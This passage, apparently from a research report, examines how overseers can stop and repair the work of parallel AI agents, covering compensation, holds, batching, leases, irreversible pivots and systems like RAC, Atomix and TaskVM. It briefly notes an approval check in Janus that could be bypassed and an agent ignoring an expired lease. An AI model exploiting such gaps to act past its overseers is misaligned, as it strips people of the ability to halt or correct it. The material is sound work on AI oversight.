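Undoing one action can force the system to undo others. If transaction 2 has used data from transaction 1, rolling back transaction 1 means also rolling back transaction 2, then anything that used data from transaction 2, and so on. Databases usually prevent this by hiding a transaction's data until it commits. Korth and colleagues point out that this is unreasonable for long tasks, because everyone else who needs the data would have to wait. Hiding the data also doesn't help when the overseer wants to undo work that has already committed.

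Parallel agents can spread a fault quickly. Suppose that within a minute of each faulty output, two other agents read it and each produce a new output based on it. One minute after the first faulty output there are 3 affected outputs, and after five minutes there are 63, if there are enough agents. Rolling back the fault would require finding and reversing all of them.

Language models add to the problem because the data they rely on can change while they are generating text. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent still books the flight for the 14th. The booking doesn't match the new plan, even though each part of the software worked correctly.

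Khan also built a system that records which work depends on which and aborts dependent work when the work it relies on is withdrawn. In a test with three families of models, a supervising agent withdrew its plan in 120 sessions. The withdrawn plan corrupted later work without the system, but in none of the 120 sessions with it. Khan notes that aborting dependent work assumes someone can undo its effects, an assumption that fails once an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

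Compensation was meant to avoid such cascades. It corrects only the original error and leaves the dependent work in place, which helps if that work is still good. The 300 orders in the product release are worth keeping, but an agent's report based on false figures probably isn't, so an operator who corrects the figures would still have to withdraw the report.

### Effects that have left the system

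Computer scientists faced a related problem when designing programs to survive crashes. Suppose a program saves its state every ten minutes and crashes at minute 17. It restarts from the state at minute 10 and repeats the lost work. But if it instructed a cash machine to pay out £100 at minute 15, the restart doesn't return the money, and the program may pay it out again.

A program can restore its own state, but not that of a customer, a printer or another company. This is called the *output commit problem*. The usual solution is to delay each output until the system has saved everything it needs to reconstruct the state that produced it. With parallel processes, this includes the state of every other process whose messages influenced the output, so one slow process can delay another's output.

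This solution protects against crashes, but not against bad decisions. If agent B decides to send a false notice, the system can save that decision and then send the notice. A crash will never force the system to withdraw the notice, but the overseer may want to withdraw it because it is false. To cover that case, the delay before sending would also have to be longer than the oversight lag.

Restoring an agent's memory can also cause new effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes attacks in which a restored agent repeats an action or regains an expired permission. If the operator returned agent C to its state at minute 1 and let it continue, the agent would not remember the payment and could submit it again.

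Korth and colleagues leave out of their theory operations such as dispensing money or firing a missile, which they call "real", following the database researcher Jim Gray. They note that for some of these operations, no compensation can restore the earlier state.

### Interrupt the siblings or let them finish

When a saga's steps run one after another, no other step is running when compensation starts. When its branches run in parallel, the designer has to decide what happens to the other branches if one fails. Bruni, Melgratti and Montanari studied this choice for parallel sagas. The table shows how three possible policies would work in the product release, with the stop at minute 7.5.

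| Policy | Notices to correct | Old database | Compensation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt every branch, then compensate | 4,500 | Intact | Minute 7.5 |
| Let every branch finish, then compensate | 6,000 | Deleted at minute 12 | Minute 30 |
| Let each branch finish and compensate it at once | 6,000 | Deleted at minute 12 | Minute 10 for B, 20 for A and 30 for C |

Interrupting is clearly best here. Letting the siblings finish produces 1,500 more false notices and destroys the only good copy of the database.

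Interrupting a step can be worse than letting it finish if the compensating action works only on a finished step. To cancel a flight, a program needs the confirmation number that the airline returns at the end of the booking. If the operator kills the program after it has sent the request but before it has stored the number, the booking may exist but the program cannot cancel it. Waiting a few seconds for the reply would have been safer. A sensible policy for many tasks is therefore to let each branch finish its current short step but not start another.

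Parallel branches also complicate the order of compensation. An ordinary saga compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Branches that don't depend on one another can compensate in any order, or all at once. If one branch has used another's output, the branch that used it normally has to compensate first.

There is no agreed general account of these choices. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) reviewed the theory of compensation and found many formal systems but no accepted standard. A developer who reads that a product "supports compensation" still has to find out what it does with siblings.

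### Repairing the product release

The old database still exists at minute 7.5, but a plain rollback to it would lose the 300 orders. The customers would believe they had bought something, while the company would have no record of the sale.

A better repair is to restore the old database and then enter the 300 orders in it. This is sound in Korth and colleagues' sense if the customers would have placed the same orders in the old system, but some may not have. If the new database showed a price of £10 for a £100 product, the company has to decide whether to honour the price or cancel the order. If the old database was still accepting orders, both systems may have sold the last unit of the same product.

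Each false notice needs a correction, and sending 4,500 corrections at 10 a second takes 7.5 minutes, as long as sending the original notices did. The corrections have to wait until the old database is working again, or they would send customers to a system that isn't ready. So one repair depends on the other, even though agents A and B worked independently.

Suppose the corrections start at minute 10. If agent B sends them in the original order, each customer gets the correction 10 minutes after the false notice. If it works backwards, as a saga normally would, the last customer waits only 2.5 minutes but the first waits 17.5. The average is 10 minutes either way. Agent B has no reason to work backwards, since the notices don't depend on one another, and the customers who received the notice first have had the most time to act on it.

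The company needs the supplier's help to recover the payment. It can ask for the money back, but the supplier doesn't have the money until minute 30. After that, the supplier may agree to return it, refuse, or have already spent it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program was processing 212 small customer orders when it went wrong, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Over 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders to the market and carried out more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC puts the volume at more than 397 million shares.

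The trouble started when a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers and nobody checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had moved that function to another part of the program and never retested the old code.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because the old code on those servers then began sending unwanted orders too.

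Their mistake shows a risk of rollback unrelated to outside effects. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works under current conditions. Knight's staff apparently assumed the newest change had caused the fault, which is often a good guess, but in this case the older version was the dangerous one.

After the orders stopped, Knight still held unwanted positions worth "several billion dollars", a figure from the regulator cited in City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight could compensate for them by trading in the opposite direction, but the error cost it more than $460 million, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

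Regulators also said that Knight had ignored dozens of error messages before the unwanted orders began. The firm therefore had some time to prevent the orders and didn't use it. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that its safeguards were inadequate.

### Robust Agent Compensation and SagaLLM

Developers have begun to build compensation into agent software. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, applies the saga to agents. A language model first plans the whole task, including a compensating action for each step, and converts the plan into a program. If something unexpected happens, the system reverses the completed steps and makes a new plan.

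Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, separate recovery from planning. The agent chooses its actions one at a time, while another program records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, that program does the following:

1. It tries the call again if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
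3. If that fails too, it reverses all the completed actions, starting with those on which no others depend.
4. It tells the agent what has happened, and the agent decides how to continue.

To reverse an action, RAC needs a matching tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and the right inputs for it. The developer can list both in advance, or the tool's maker can name the matching tool in its description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them.

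Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM with an ordinary LangGraph agent and with the same agent given recovery instructions in its prompt. On five planning tasks with announced disruptions, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task and finished in 14 to 32 seconds, while SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens and took 106 to 646 seconds. But the ordinary agent also solved all five tasks every time, using about as many tokens and as much time as RAC, so these tasks don't show that an agent needs either system.

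The more informative tests included failures that the task description didn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures in brackets are for GPT-5.4, a more capable model.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0 (0) | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (3) |
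| Schedule jobs while machines fail permanently | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 2 (0) | 3 (3) |
| Book three flights; the third always fails | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) |

RAC did best overall, but the last row matters most for an overseer, because passing that task required the system to cancel two bookings that had succeeded. RAC managed this twice with the weaker model and never with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues suspect that the more capable model invented facts. RAC also used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on this task, contrary to the general pattern.

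Three attempts per task is very few, and both models are now old. Perera and colleagues' tables also give RAC's success count on one of the planning tasks as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another. SagaLLM may be at a disadvantage because its published code didn't run, and the researchers had to repair it after its makers didn't reply.

When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on the task with permanent machine failures, it made ten new plans, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it failed. These actions were harmless in a simulation, but in a real business each might have cancelled an order that someone was relying on.

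RAC has a different weakness. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that an error message in every such case would block ordinary operations such as printing text, which has no "unprint". But a tool that sends email may have no compensating action either. If RAC found no way to correct agent B's notices, it would skip them as harmless. An overseer should therefore ask for a list of the actions RAC skipped as well as those it reversed.

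### When nobody knows whether a step happened

Compensation requires knowing which actions took place. Suppose an agent asks an accounting service to create an invoice and receives no answer. The service may have rejected the request, created the invoice or not yet processed it.

A wrong guess causes problems either way. If the agent repeats the request, the customer may receive two invoices. If it tries to delete the invoice before the service has created it, there is nothing to delete, and the invoice appears a minute later. The deletion can also time out, which leaves the agent with two unknown outcomes instead of one.

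Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, study how an agent should proceed when the outcome of an action is unclear or a task is only partly done. The agent may be able to query the service, wait, continue with other work, compensate or hand the problem to a person. It can also repeat the request with the same *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service detect a repeat and ignore it. Repeating the request this way is safe only while the service still stores the key.

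Their system keeps a list of every state that fits the evidence so far and forbids any action that would break a safety rule in even one of them. For example, if an invoice may still be on its way, the agent can't send a second request without a valid key, even if the chance of a duplicate is small. A planner then recommends one of the permitted actions.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with two language models on 58 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair the model received only the evidence, and in the other it also received the planner's advice. The same safety rules applied to both runs.

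| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with proof of safe completion | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed by the models | 399 | 272 |

The advice helped a great deal, although nearly half the runs still ended without such proof. The planning may not have been responsible, since simple rules might have given the models equally good advice. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases.

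Zhu and colleagues also gave the planner a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays. Companies seldom have such a list. An outside accounting service, for example, may not publish a maximum delay, and without one the agent can't tell when it is safe to stop waiting.

Overseers of parallel agents will often face this problem, since a sudden stop can cut off many agents between a request and its reply. If 20 agents each have one request open when the operator stops them, the operator may have to investigate 20 outcomes before anyone can start to compensate.

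### How much research deals with recovery

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, most of them from 2023 to 2026. They found some form of rollback in 27, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person classified a sample of the works, at least one of the two coders found rollback in 19, but both found it in only 11. The count also combines restoring an agent's own data, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe that the last is rarer still. The survey focuses on memory, so it probably misses some research on transactions and workflows.

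None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses and what it costs, although database operators routinely measure such things. A company that relies on an agent's ability to repair its mistakes would have to run its own tests.

### Does compensation make late oversight acceptable?

A slow stop is tolerable on the grounds that the company can put things right afterwards only if a compensating action exists, succeeds and arrives in time, and nobody suffers harm in between. Anthropic's finding that irreversible actions are rare seems to support relying on later repair, but those conditions still have to be met.

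A compensating action often exists, but it may undo only part of the effect. If an agent has published a patient's medical record, deleting the page keeps out new readers, but earlier readers still know what it said. Before an agent starts work, developers can check whether each of its tools has a compensating action and how much of the effect that action would undo. RAC skips this check when it treats a missing compensating action as proof that there is nothing to repair.

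Whether the compensation will succeed is harder to predict. The supplier may refuse to return a payment, and a cancellation may time out. In Perera and colleagues' flight test, systems built for compensation often failed to cancel two simulated bookings. The people in charge can also make the wrong repair under pressure, as Knight's staff did.

Timing imposes a second deadline after the commitment point. Let L be the oversight lag, R the time the repair takes and H the time from when the fault first becomes observable to when the harm occurs. The repair prevents the harm only if

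L + R < H.

Suppose the company has to pay wages three days after agent C's mistaken payment, and the supplier takes five days to return the money. The company can't pay its staff on time, even though it later recovers the full amount. A faster stop command would help only if it came in time to cancel the payment.

Parallel agents increase R because they can act faster than people can repair the effects of their actions. If a clerk needs one minute to check each of the 300 orders, the work takes five hours. By then, some customers may have bought the product elsewhere.

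The last premise, that nobody was harmed in between, is stricter than the argument requires. A customer who receives a correction ten minutes after a false notice has usually lost very little, and most companies would accept that loss to avoid checking every message. The argument depends on how the remaining harm compares with the burden of earlier oversight.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 orders a day, 1% of them are faulty and each refund costs £5. Refunds cost £50 a day, whereas checking every order for one minute would take almost 17 hours of work, so late correction is clearly better. But suppose one faulty order in 100 also causes an unrecoverable loss of £100,000. Such a loss happens about once every ten days and costs £10,000 a day on average, 200 times as much as the refunds. A company that looked only at its refunds in the first week would probably conclude that the arrangement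 was working well.

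## Designing where and when actions commit

If an action could cause an unrecoverable loss of £100,000, the stop command needs to arrive before the action commits. To keep the oversight lag below the cancellation slack, a designer can shorten the lag or lengthen the slack. Running fewer actions at once also limits the damage if the stop is late.

### Holds

A hold is a deliberate delay between preparing an effect and releasing it. For example, the agent writes a notice and puts it in an outbox, and a separate program sends it some minutes later unless someone has removed it. The "undo send" button in many email programs works this way. The program waits a few seconds before sending, and the button cancels the message during that wait rather than recalling it afterward. SoundGate also holds effects, but it waits for a person's approval, whereas a timed hold releases the effect if nobody objects.

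In the product release, agent B writes 10 notices a second from minute 0, and the operator's stop takes effect at minute 7.5. If each notice is held for 5 minutes before it is sent, only those written in the first 2.5 minutes have gone out by then.

| Length of the hold | Notices sent before the stop |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| 7 minutes | 300 |
| More than 7.5 minutes | 0 |

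Let p be the time when the agent prepares an action, o the time when the fault first becomes observable, L the oversight lag and h the length of the hold. The action commits at p + h, and the stop takes effect at o + L. The stop comes in time if p + h > o + L, which means

h > (o − p) + L.

The hold has to cover the time until the fault is observable plus the lag. For B's first notice, that is 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 minutes. A company that considered only its operator's reaction time might choose a hold of 4.5 minutes, and it would still send the 1,800 false notices that B wrote before anyone could see the fault.

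Agent C's payment needs a shorter hold. If the company waits 3 minutes before submitting it, and the bank still allows 3 minutes for a cancellation, the bank's deadline moves from minute 5 to minute 8. The operator then has half a minute to spare.

A hold delays every action, including the great majority that are correct. It also doesn't help if the released effect is the first sign of the fault. Suppose the operator learns of the false notices only from a customer's complaint, three minutes after the first notice arrives. With an 8-minute hold, the first notice arrives at minute 8, the complaint at minute 11, and the stop at minute 15.5. By then the outbox has released 4,500 notices, the same number as without a hold.

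In that case, a hold helps only if a person or program checks the outbox. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that passes results to its next steps only after automatic validation. The validation looks for execution errors and uses the language model's own confidence, so it may miss a mistake the model is confident about.

The check also has to apply to the action that eventually leaves the outbox. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) presents a system that holds a payment until the record of the decision permitting it is safely on disk. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that the system tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step instead of to the specific proposal, so approval for a payment of 100 could count for one of 1,000,000. The system had passed its own audit, and his first repair could still be bypassed in five ways.

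### Batches and move-and-wait

If the fault can be detected only after notices go out, the company can release a small batch and wait. Suppose agent B sends 60 notices and then waits 8 minutes before sending the next 60. The fault takes 3 minutes to show and stopping B takes another 4.5, so the operator can stop B before the second batch.

| Plan | Sent before the stop | Time to send all 6,000 if nothing is wrong |
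|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 4,500 | 10 minutes |
| 60 at a time, with 8-minute waits | 60 | 13 hours 22 minutes |
| 60, then 600, then 5,340, with 8-minute waits | 60 | 26 minutes |

Growing batches are much faster because they need only two waits instead of 99, but they are riskier if the fault is slow to appear. If it took an hour to appear, the third plan would send every notice before anyone saw the fault, while the second would have sent fewer than 500 by then.

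A small first batch can also miss a rare fault. If 1 customer in 100 gets a false notice, the first 60 notices have a 55% chance of containing no false ones. The next 600 would almost certainly contain some, but someone would have to recognise a handful of complaints as signs of a fault. The limit has to apply to all parallel agents together, because ten agents that each send 60 notices before waiting will have sent 600 before anyone checks them.

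People adopt a similar method when they work with delayed information. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how a delay affects the time an operator needs to do a simple task with a remote-controlled device. Such delays matter in space, where a signal takes seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Ferrell (1965) reports in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously began to "move and wait". They made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one.

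Black (1970) tested this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, using a mechanical arm that could move much like a human one. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg while watching the arm on a television screen with a 3.5-second delay. The tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, and the total time rose in proportion to the number of waits. The same is true of batches, where the 99 waits take up 792 of the 802 minutes.

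The delay slowed some parts of the task more than others. Carrying the object across the table took up a smaller share of the time than before, while the final positioning took up a larger share. Participants needed to wait more often where the task required precision. An agent could follow the same pattern by copying a thousand database records without pausing and then waiting before it deletes the originals.

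### Putting the irreversible step last

Some tasks combine steps that a compensating action can counteract with steps that nothing can. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a type of database transaction that allows both. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, distinguish *compensatable* steps from *retriable* ones, which will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying. Database researchers call a step that is neither a *pivot*. A task with one pivot is safe from getting stuck if its steps run in this order:

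1. The compensatable steps come first. If one fails, the system can compensate for those before it.
2. The pivot follows. If it fails, the system can still go back.
3. The retriable steps come last. The system can no longer go back, but it can be sure of finishing.

Agent A's migration breaks this rule. It deletes the old database at minute 12 but keeps working until minute 20, so if it fails in between, the company can't return to the old database. If the agent finished and tested the new database before deleting the old one at minute 20, the slack would rise from 9 minutes to 17. If the company kept the old copy for another week, the operator would have that long to discover a fault. The company would have to pay to store both, and the old copy would become less useful every day as customers placed orders in the new one.

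An irreversible step can't always come last, because other steps may need its result. For example, an agent may have to buy a dataset before it can analyse it. The word "retriable" can also mislead an overseer, since it means only that the step will succeed, whether or not anyone still wants it to. If the operator discovers after the pivot that the whole task was a mistake, finishing the remaining steps may leave the database consistent but won't correct the mistake.

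Parallel agents create a further problem. Suppose agent C's payment rents the server for the new database. Agent A's pivot is the deletion, and C's is the payment. Even if each agent leaves its pivot until last, one pivot has to happen before the other, or both have to happen together.

| Order | What may happen next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A deletes, then C pays | The bank rejects the payment | The company has neither the old database nor a server for the new one |
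| C pays, then A deletes | The operator stops the release | The company has paid for a server it doesn't need |
| Both at once | Either | Either |

Neither agent can solve this by reordering its own steps, because the last step of one agent's work is not the last step of the whole task. Someone has to compare the half-finished outcomes and choose the less harmful one. Here that means making the payment first and deleting only after the payment is final at minute 30.

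With 20 agents and one pivot each, there are 19 gaps in which the task can stop half done. Leaving 8 minutes between pivots so that the operator can react to each one would take more than two and a half hours. Removing a pivot is often better. If the server company lets customers cancel within 14 days, C's payment becomes compensatable, and only A's deletion must wait until the end.

### Permission that expires

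A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. A *lease* avoids this problem because the agent's permission runs out unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, for say, 10 seconds, the server allows no changes to that file without the computer's approval. If the computer doesn't respond to a request for approval, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

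An overseer could give each agent a 60-second lease and keep renewing it. If the network fails or the overseer stops sending renewals, the leases run out and every agent stops within a minute. When the network works, a direct stop command is faster because it arrives in about 5 seconds, while a lease has 30 seconds left on average. It therefore makes sense to use both.

Short leases limit the damage but need frequent renewal. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what constant checking would require, and longer leases reduced it little further. For an overseer, false stops are probably a bigger drawback than renewal traffic. If the program that renews the leases is down for two minutes, all the agents stop, even if they were doing nothing wrong.

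If a program renews the lease automatically, the renewal proves only that the program is running, and the operator may be asleep. But a person who has to press a button every minute will probably soon press it without looking. A compromise is to let the program renew the lease only while its own checks pass and a person has responded within the last half hour.

Gray and Cheriton warn that a computer with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. A faulty agent could do the same by ignoring the deadline. The service that carries out the action should therefore itself check whether the lease has expired.

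A lease can also expire partway through an operation that is unsafe to interrupt. The file operations in Gray and Cheriton's system were short compared with their leases, but a migration can easily outlast its lease. Suppose the overseer last renewed agent A's 5-minute lease at minute 8. The lease expires at minute 13, when the old database is gone and the new one is incomplete.

To avoid this, the agent should begin a critical stretch only if its lease lasts until the next safe state. A needs 8 minutes from the deletion to the end of the migration, so its lease should have at least 8 minutes left at minute 12. A will then keep running for those 8 minutes even if the overseer is silent, but stopping it during that time would do more harm than good anyway. When a lease runs out, a controlled halt, like stop category 1 for machines, is usually better than cutting the agent off.

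### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holds with compensation and rules about order. Its program runs between the agents and their tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that declares what kind of effect the tool has. In the paper's main example, an agent books a holiday.

| Kind of effect | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
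|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | It happens at once | Atomix cancels the reservation, perhaps for a fee |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | It waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | It waits, and the agent learns that the email is in a queue | Atomix discards it |

Effects that belong together form a transaction. Atomix releases the waiting effects only after several checks:

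1. The orchestrator, the program that directs the agents, *seals* the transaction. After that, no further reading or effect may join it.
2. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. Each transaction T has a number e(T), its *epoch*, which fixes its place in the order. Each resource r has a *frontier*, which the orchestrator moves forward to an epoch once all transactions with lower numbers on that resource have finished. T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource that it has read or would change.
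3. If another transaction has meanwhile changed something that T read, T aborts and tries again.
4. The developer can add a final check that may still refuse the transaction.

Suppose one agent is cancelling order 17 under epoch 4 while another tries to change the delivery address of the same order under epoch 5. The second agent's change has to wait until the cancellation finishes, and then aborts because the order has changed since that agent read it. An agent working on order 18 does not have to wait for either.

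Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether tasks sent emails they should not have sent. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for ending a task, such as a tool failure, a timeout or outdated information.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
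| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods that hold the email | 0 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking everything. Atomix needed 17 lines of code for the email tool, while the two other successful methods needed 50 and 30. The result for the wrong class matters more in practice because it shows how much depends on a label that a developer writes by hand.

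In another test, GPT-4.1 handled a shop's customer requests while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, 17 of 30 tasks (57%) succeeded without leaving any errors behind. Returning to a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), and the other methods succeeded on at most 7%. But the checkpoint method can resend an email when it repeats a step.

When four agents worked on the same order, they made about five conflicting changes per run without protection and none with Atomix. Locking the order for each agent's whole task also prevented conflicts, but made the agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. The wait would be far longer if an agent spent minutes on its task.

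Atomix releases an effect once the task is complete and no earlier work can interfere, whether or not people have had time to discover a fault. If each of agent B's notices were its own transaction, most of the 4,500 would still go out before minute 7.5. If all 6,000 were one transaction, Atomix could not seal it until B had written the last notice at minute 10, so the operator could stop them all. A company could also use the final check to impose a timed hold.

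Atomix can't solve the two-pivot problem either. It releases several irreversible effects one after another, and if the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, it records the task as partly committed. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no program in Atomix's position can prevent this, because email servers and most other services don't offer a way to prepare an action and confirm it later.

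An agent that hangs in the middle of a task can also hold up the others. The frontier of every resource it uses stops moving, and later effects on those resources cannot commit until the orchestrator stops waiting for the agent.

### How TaskVM discards outdated actions

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases like the flight booked for 14 June, where the user changes the task while the model is still choosing its next action. The paper's system, TaskVM, is for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing.

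When the user presses pause, TaskVM halts the agent at the end of the current step. If the user then changes the task, TaskVM increases a counter, called an epoch, that identifies the version of the instructions. TaskVM discards any action that the model began working out under an older version, before the action reaches the application. Suppose the model needs 20 seconds to work out how to move a meeting to Tuesday. After 5 seconds, the user pauses the agent and changes the day to Thursday. When the model proposes the click for Tuesday at second 20, TaskVM discards it.

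The check shortens the lag because an action can be stopped without waiting for the model or changing its output. The check can't stop or undo a click that the application has already received, and Yang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

In the paper's tests, TaskVM passed the check for halting on command in all 36 tasks. Only some of the tasks involved interruptions or changed instructions, so many of these passes may have been easy. TaskVM fully met the requirements of 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same model without it, but the difference could be due to chance. It also took 2.2 times as long, about 9 minutes per task instead of 4. Most of the extra time went to translating what was on the screen into a description of the task and checking the results. Comparing two version numbers takes almost no time, so a developer could adopt that part alone.

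### When holding back does harm

All these designs slow something down, and delay can do harm of its own. Let q be the chance that a hold prevents a faulty action, D the harm it then avoids, and w the harm from each minute of delay. A hold of h minutes is worthwhile if

q × D > h × w.

If a false notice would cost the company £10,000 and the hold has a 1% chance of preventing it, the hold is worth £100. Delaying an ordinary notice by eight minutes might cost £16. But if the notice warns customers that a heater can catch fire, someone could die because of the delay.

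Actions that stop or repair something usually need an exemption from the delay. If the request to cancel agent C's payment also waited 5 minutes in the outbox, it would always miss the bank's deadline. But an exemption lets a faulty action through if someone misclassifies it, as happened with 300 emails in the Atomix test.

A held action can also go stale. Suppose an agent's offer to sell a customer the last unit of a product is held for 8 minutes, and someone buys a unit every 20 minutes on average. If purchases come at random, there is a 33% chance that the unit sells during the hold. Atomix handles this by checking again before it commits. But if the check leads the agent to write a different offer, any approval of the old one no longer applies, and the hold has to start again.

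Prepared actions keep resources from others while they wait to commit. The average number of items on hold is their arrival rate multiplied by the length of the hold. A shop that takes 5 orders a minute and holds each for 8 minutes has about 40 units reserved at any time, which other customers can't buy. This hardly matters for agent B's notices, because 4,800 emails take up little space, but 40 hotel rooms or plane seats may be a large share of what is available.

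Reviewers also get tired, and reading 6,000 notices at 5 seconds each would take more than 8 hours. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people supervise a system less well when they only watch it. Black noticed in early trials that long, complicated tasks with delayed feedback exhausted his participants, so he chose simpler ones. If the notices come from one template, a reviewer can check the template and a few examples instead. If the actions differ, a timed hold that nobody looks at still helps when an alarm may come from elsewhere, but the company shouldn't count it as a review.

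Some actions can't be paused partway, so the overseer has to make every check before they start. Janus has a separate class for irreversible effects that occur as soon as the tool has run, because its outbox can't hold them. Physical examples include a surgeon's cut and the detonation of a demolition charge.

### Deployments, payments and physical operations

For software deployments such as CrowdStrike's, growing batches are usually the best choice, because the company can see the first crashes before the other computers receive the update. A simple hold provides no such warning, because nothing runs until the company releases the update. The company should also keep the old version until the new one has run reliably. The main drawback is that computers in later batches stay vulnerable for longer, and the update may protect against an attack that is already under way.

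Holds work better for payments, because a clerk or a program can compare a payment with the invoice before any money moves, and most suppliers don't mind waiting another ten minutes. If the main worry is a wrong account number, the company can send £1 first and the rest after the supplier confirms it arrived.

With many agents paying at once, the company should also limit how much money can leave before a stop takes effect. If a fault takes 3 minutes to show and the lag adds another 4.5, a company that can afford to lose £7,500 should cap its agents' combined payments at £1,000 a minute. The cap would delay a legitimate payment of £50,000, so large payments need a separate approval.

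Physical operations often cannot be held or retried, but the operator can usually make them slower or smaller. If someone pours a liquid by remote control at 50 millilitres a second and sees the picture 3.5 seconds late, another 175 millilitres will have been poured by the time the cup looks full. The operator can avoid the spill by pouring half, waiting, and then pouring more slowly.

For a vehicle, the equivalent is a speed limit. At speed v, the lag adds v × L to the braking distance of v²/2a. If d is the distance at which the operator can first see an obstacle, the vehicle stops in time only if

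v × L + v²/2a < d.

A vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² after a lag of 2 seconds can stop before an obstacle 30 metres away only if it is travelling at about 34 km/h or less. Halving the lag raises this limit only to 43 km/h, because the braking distance from any given speed stays the same.

A lease is also useful for vehicles, since they can easily lose contact with their operator. The right response to an expired lease depends on the vehicle. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop, but a drone that switched off its motors would fall and could hit someone, so it needs enough battery and a stored route to land by itself.
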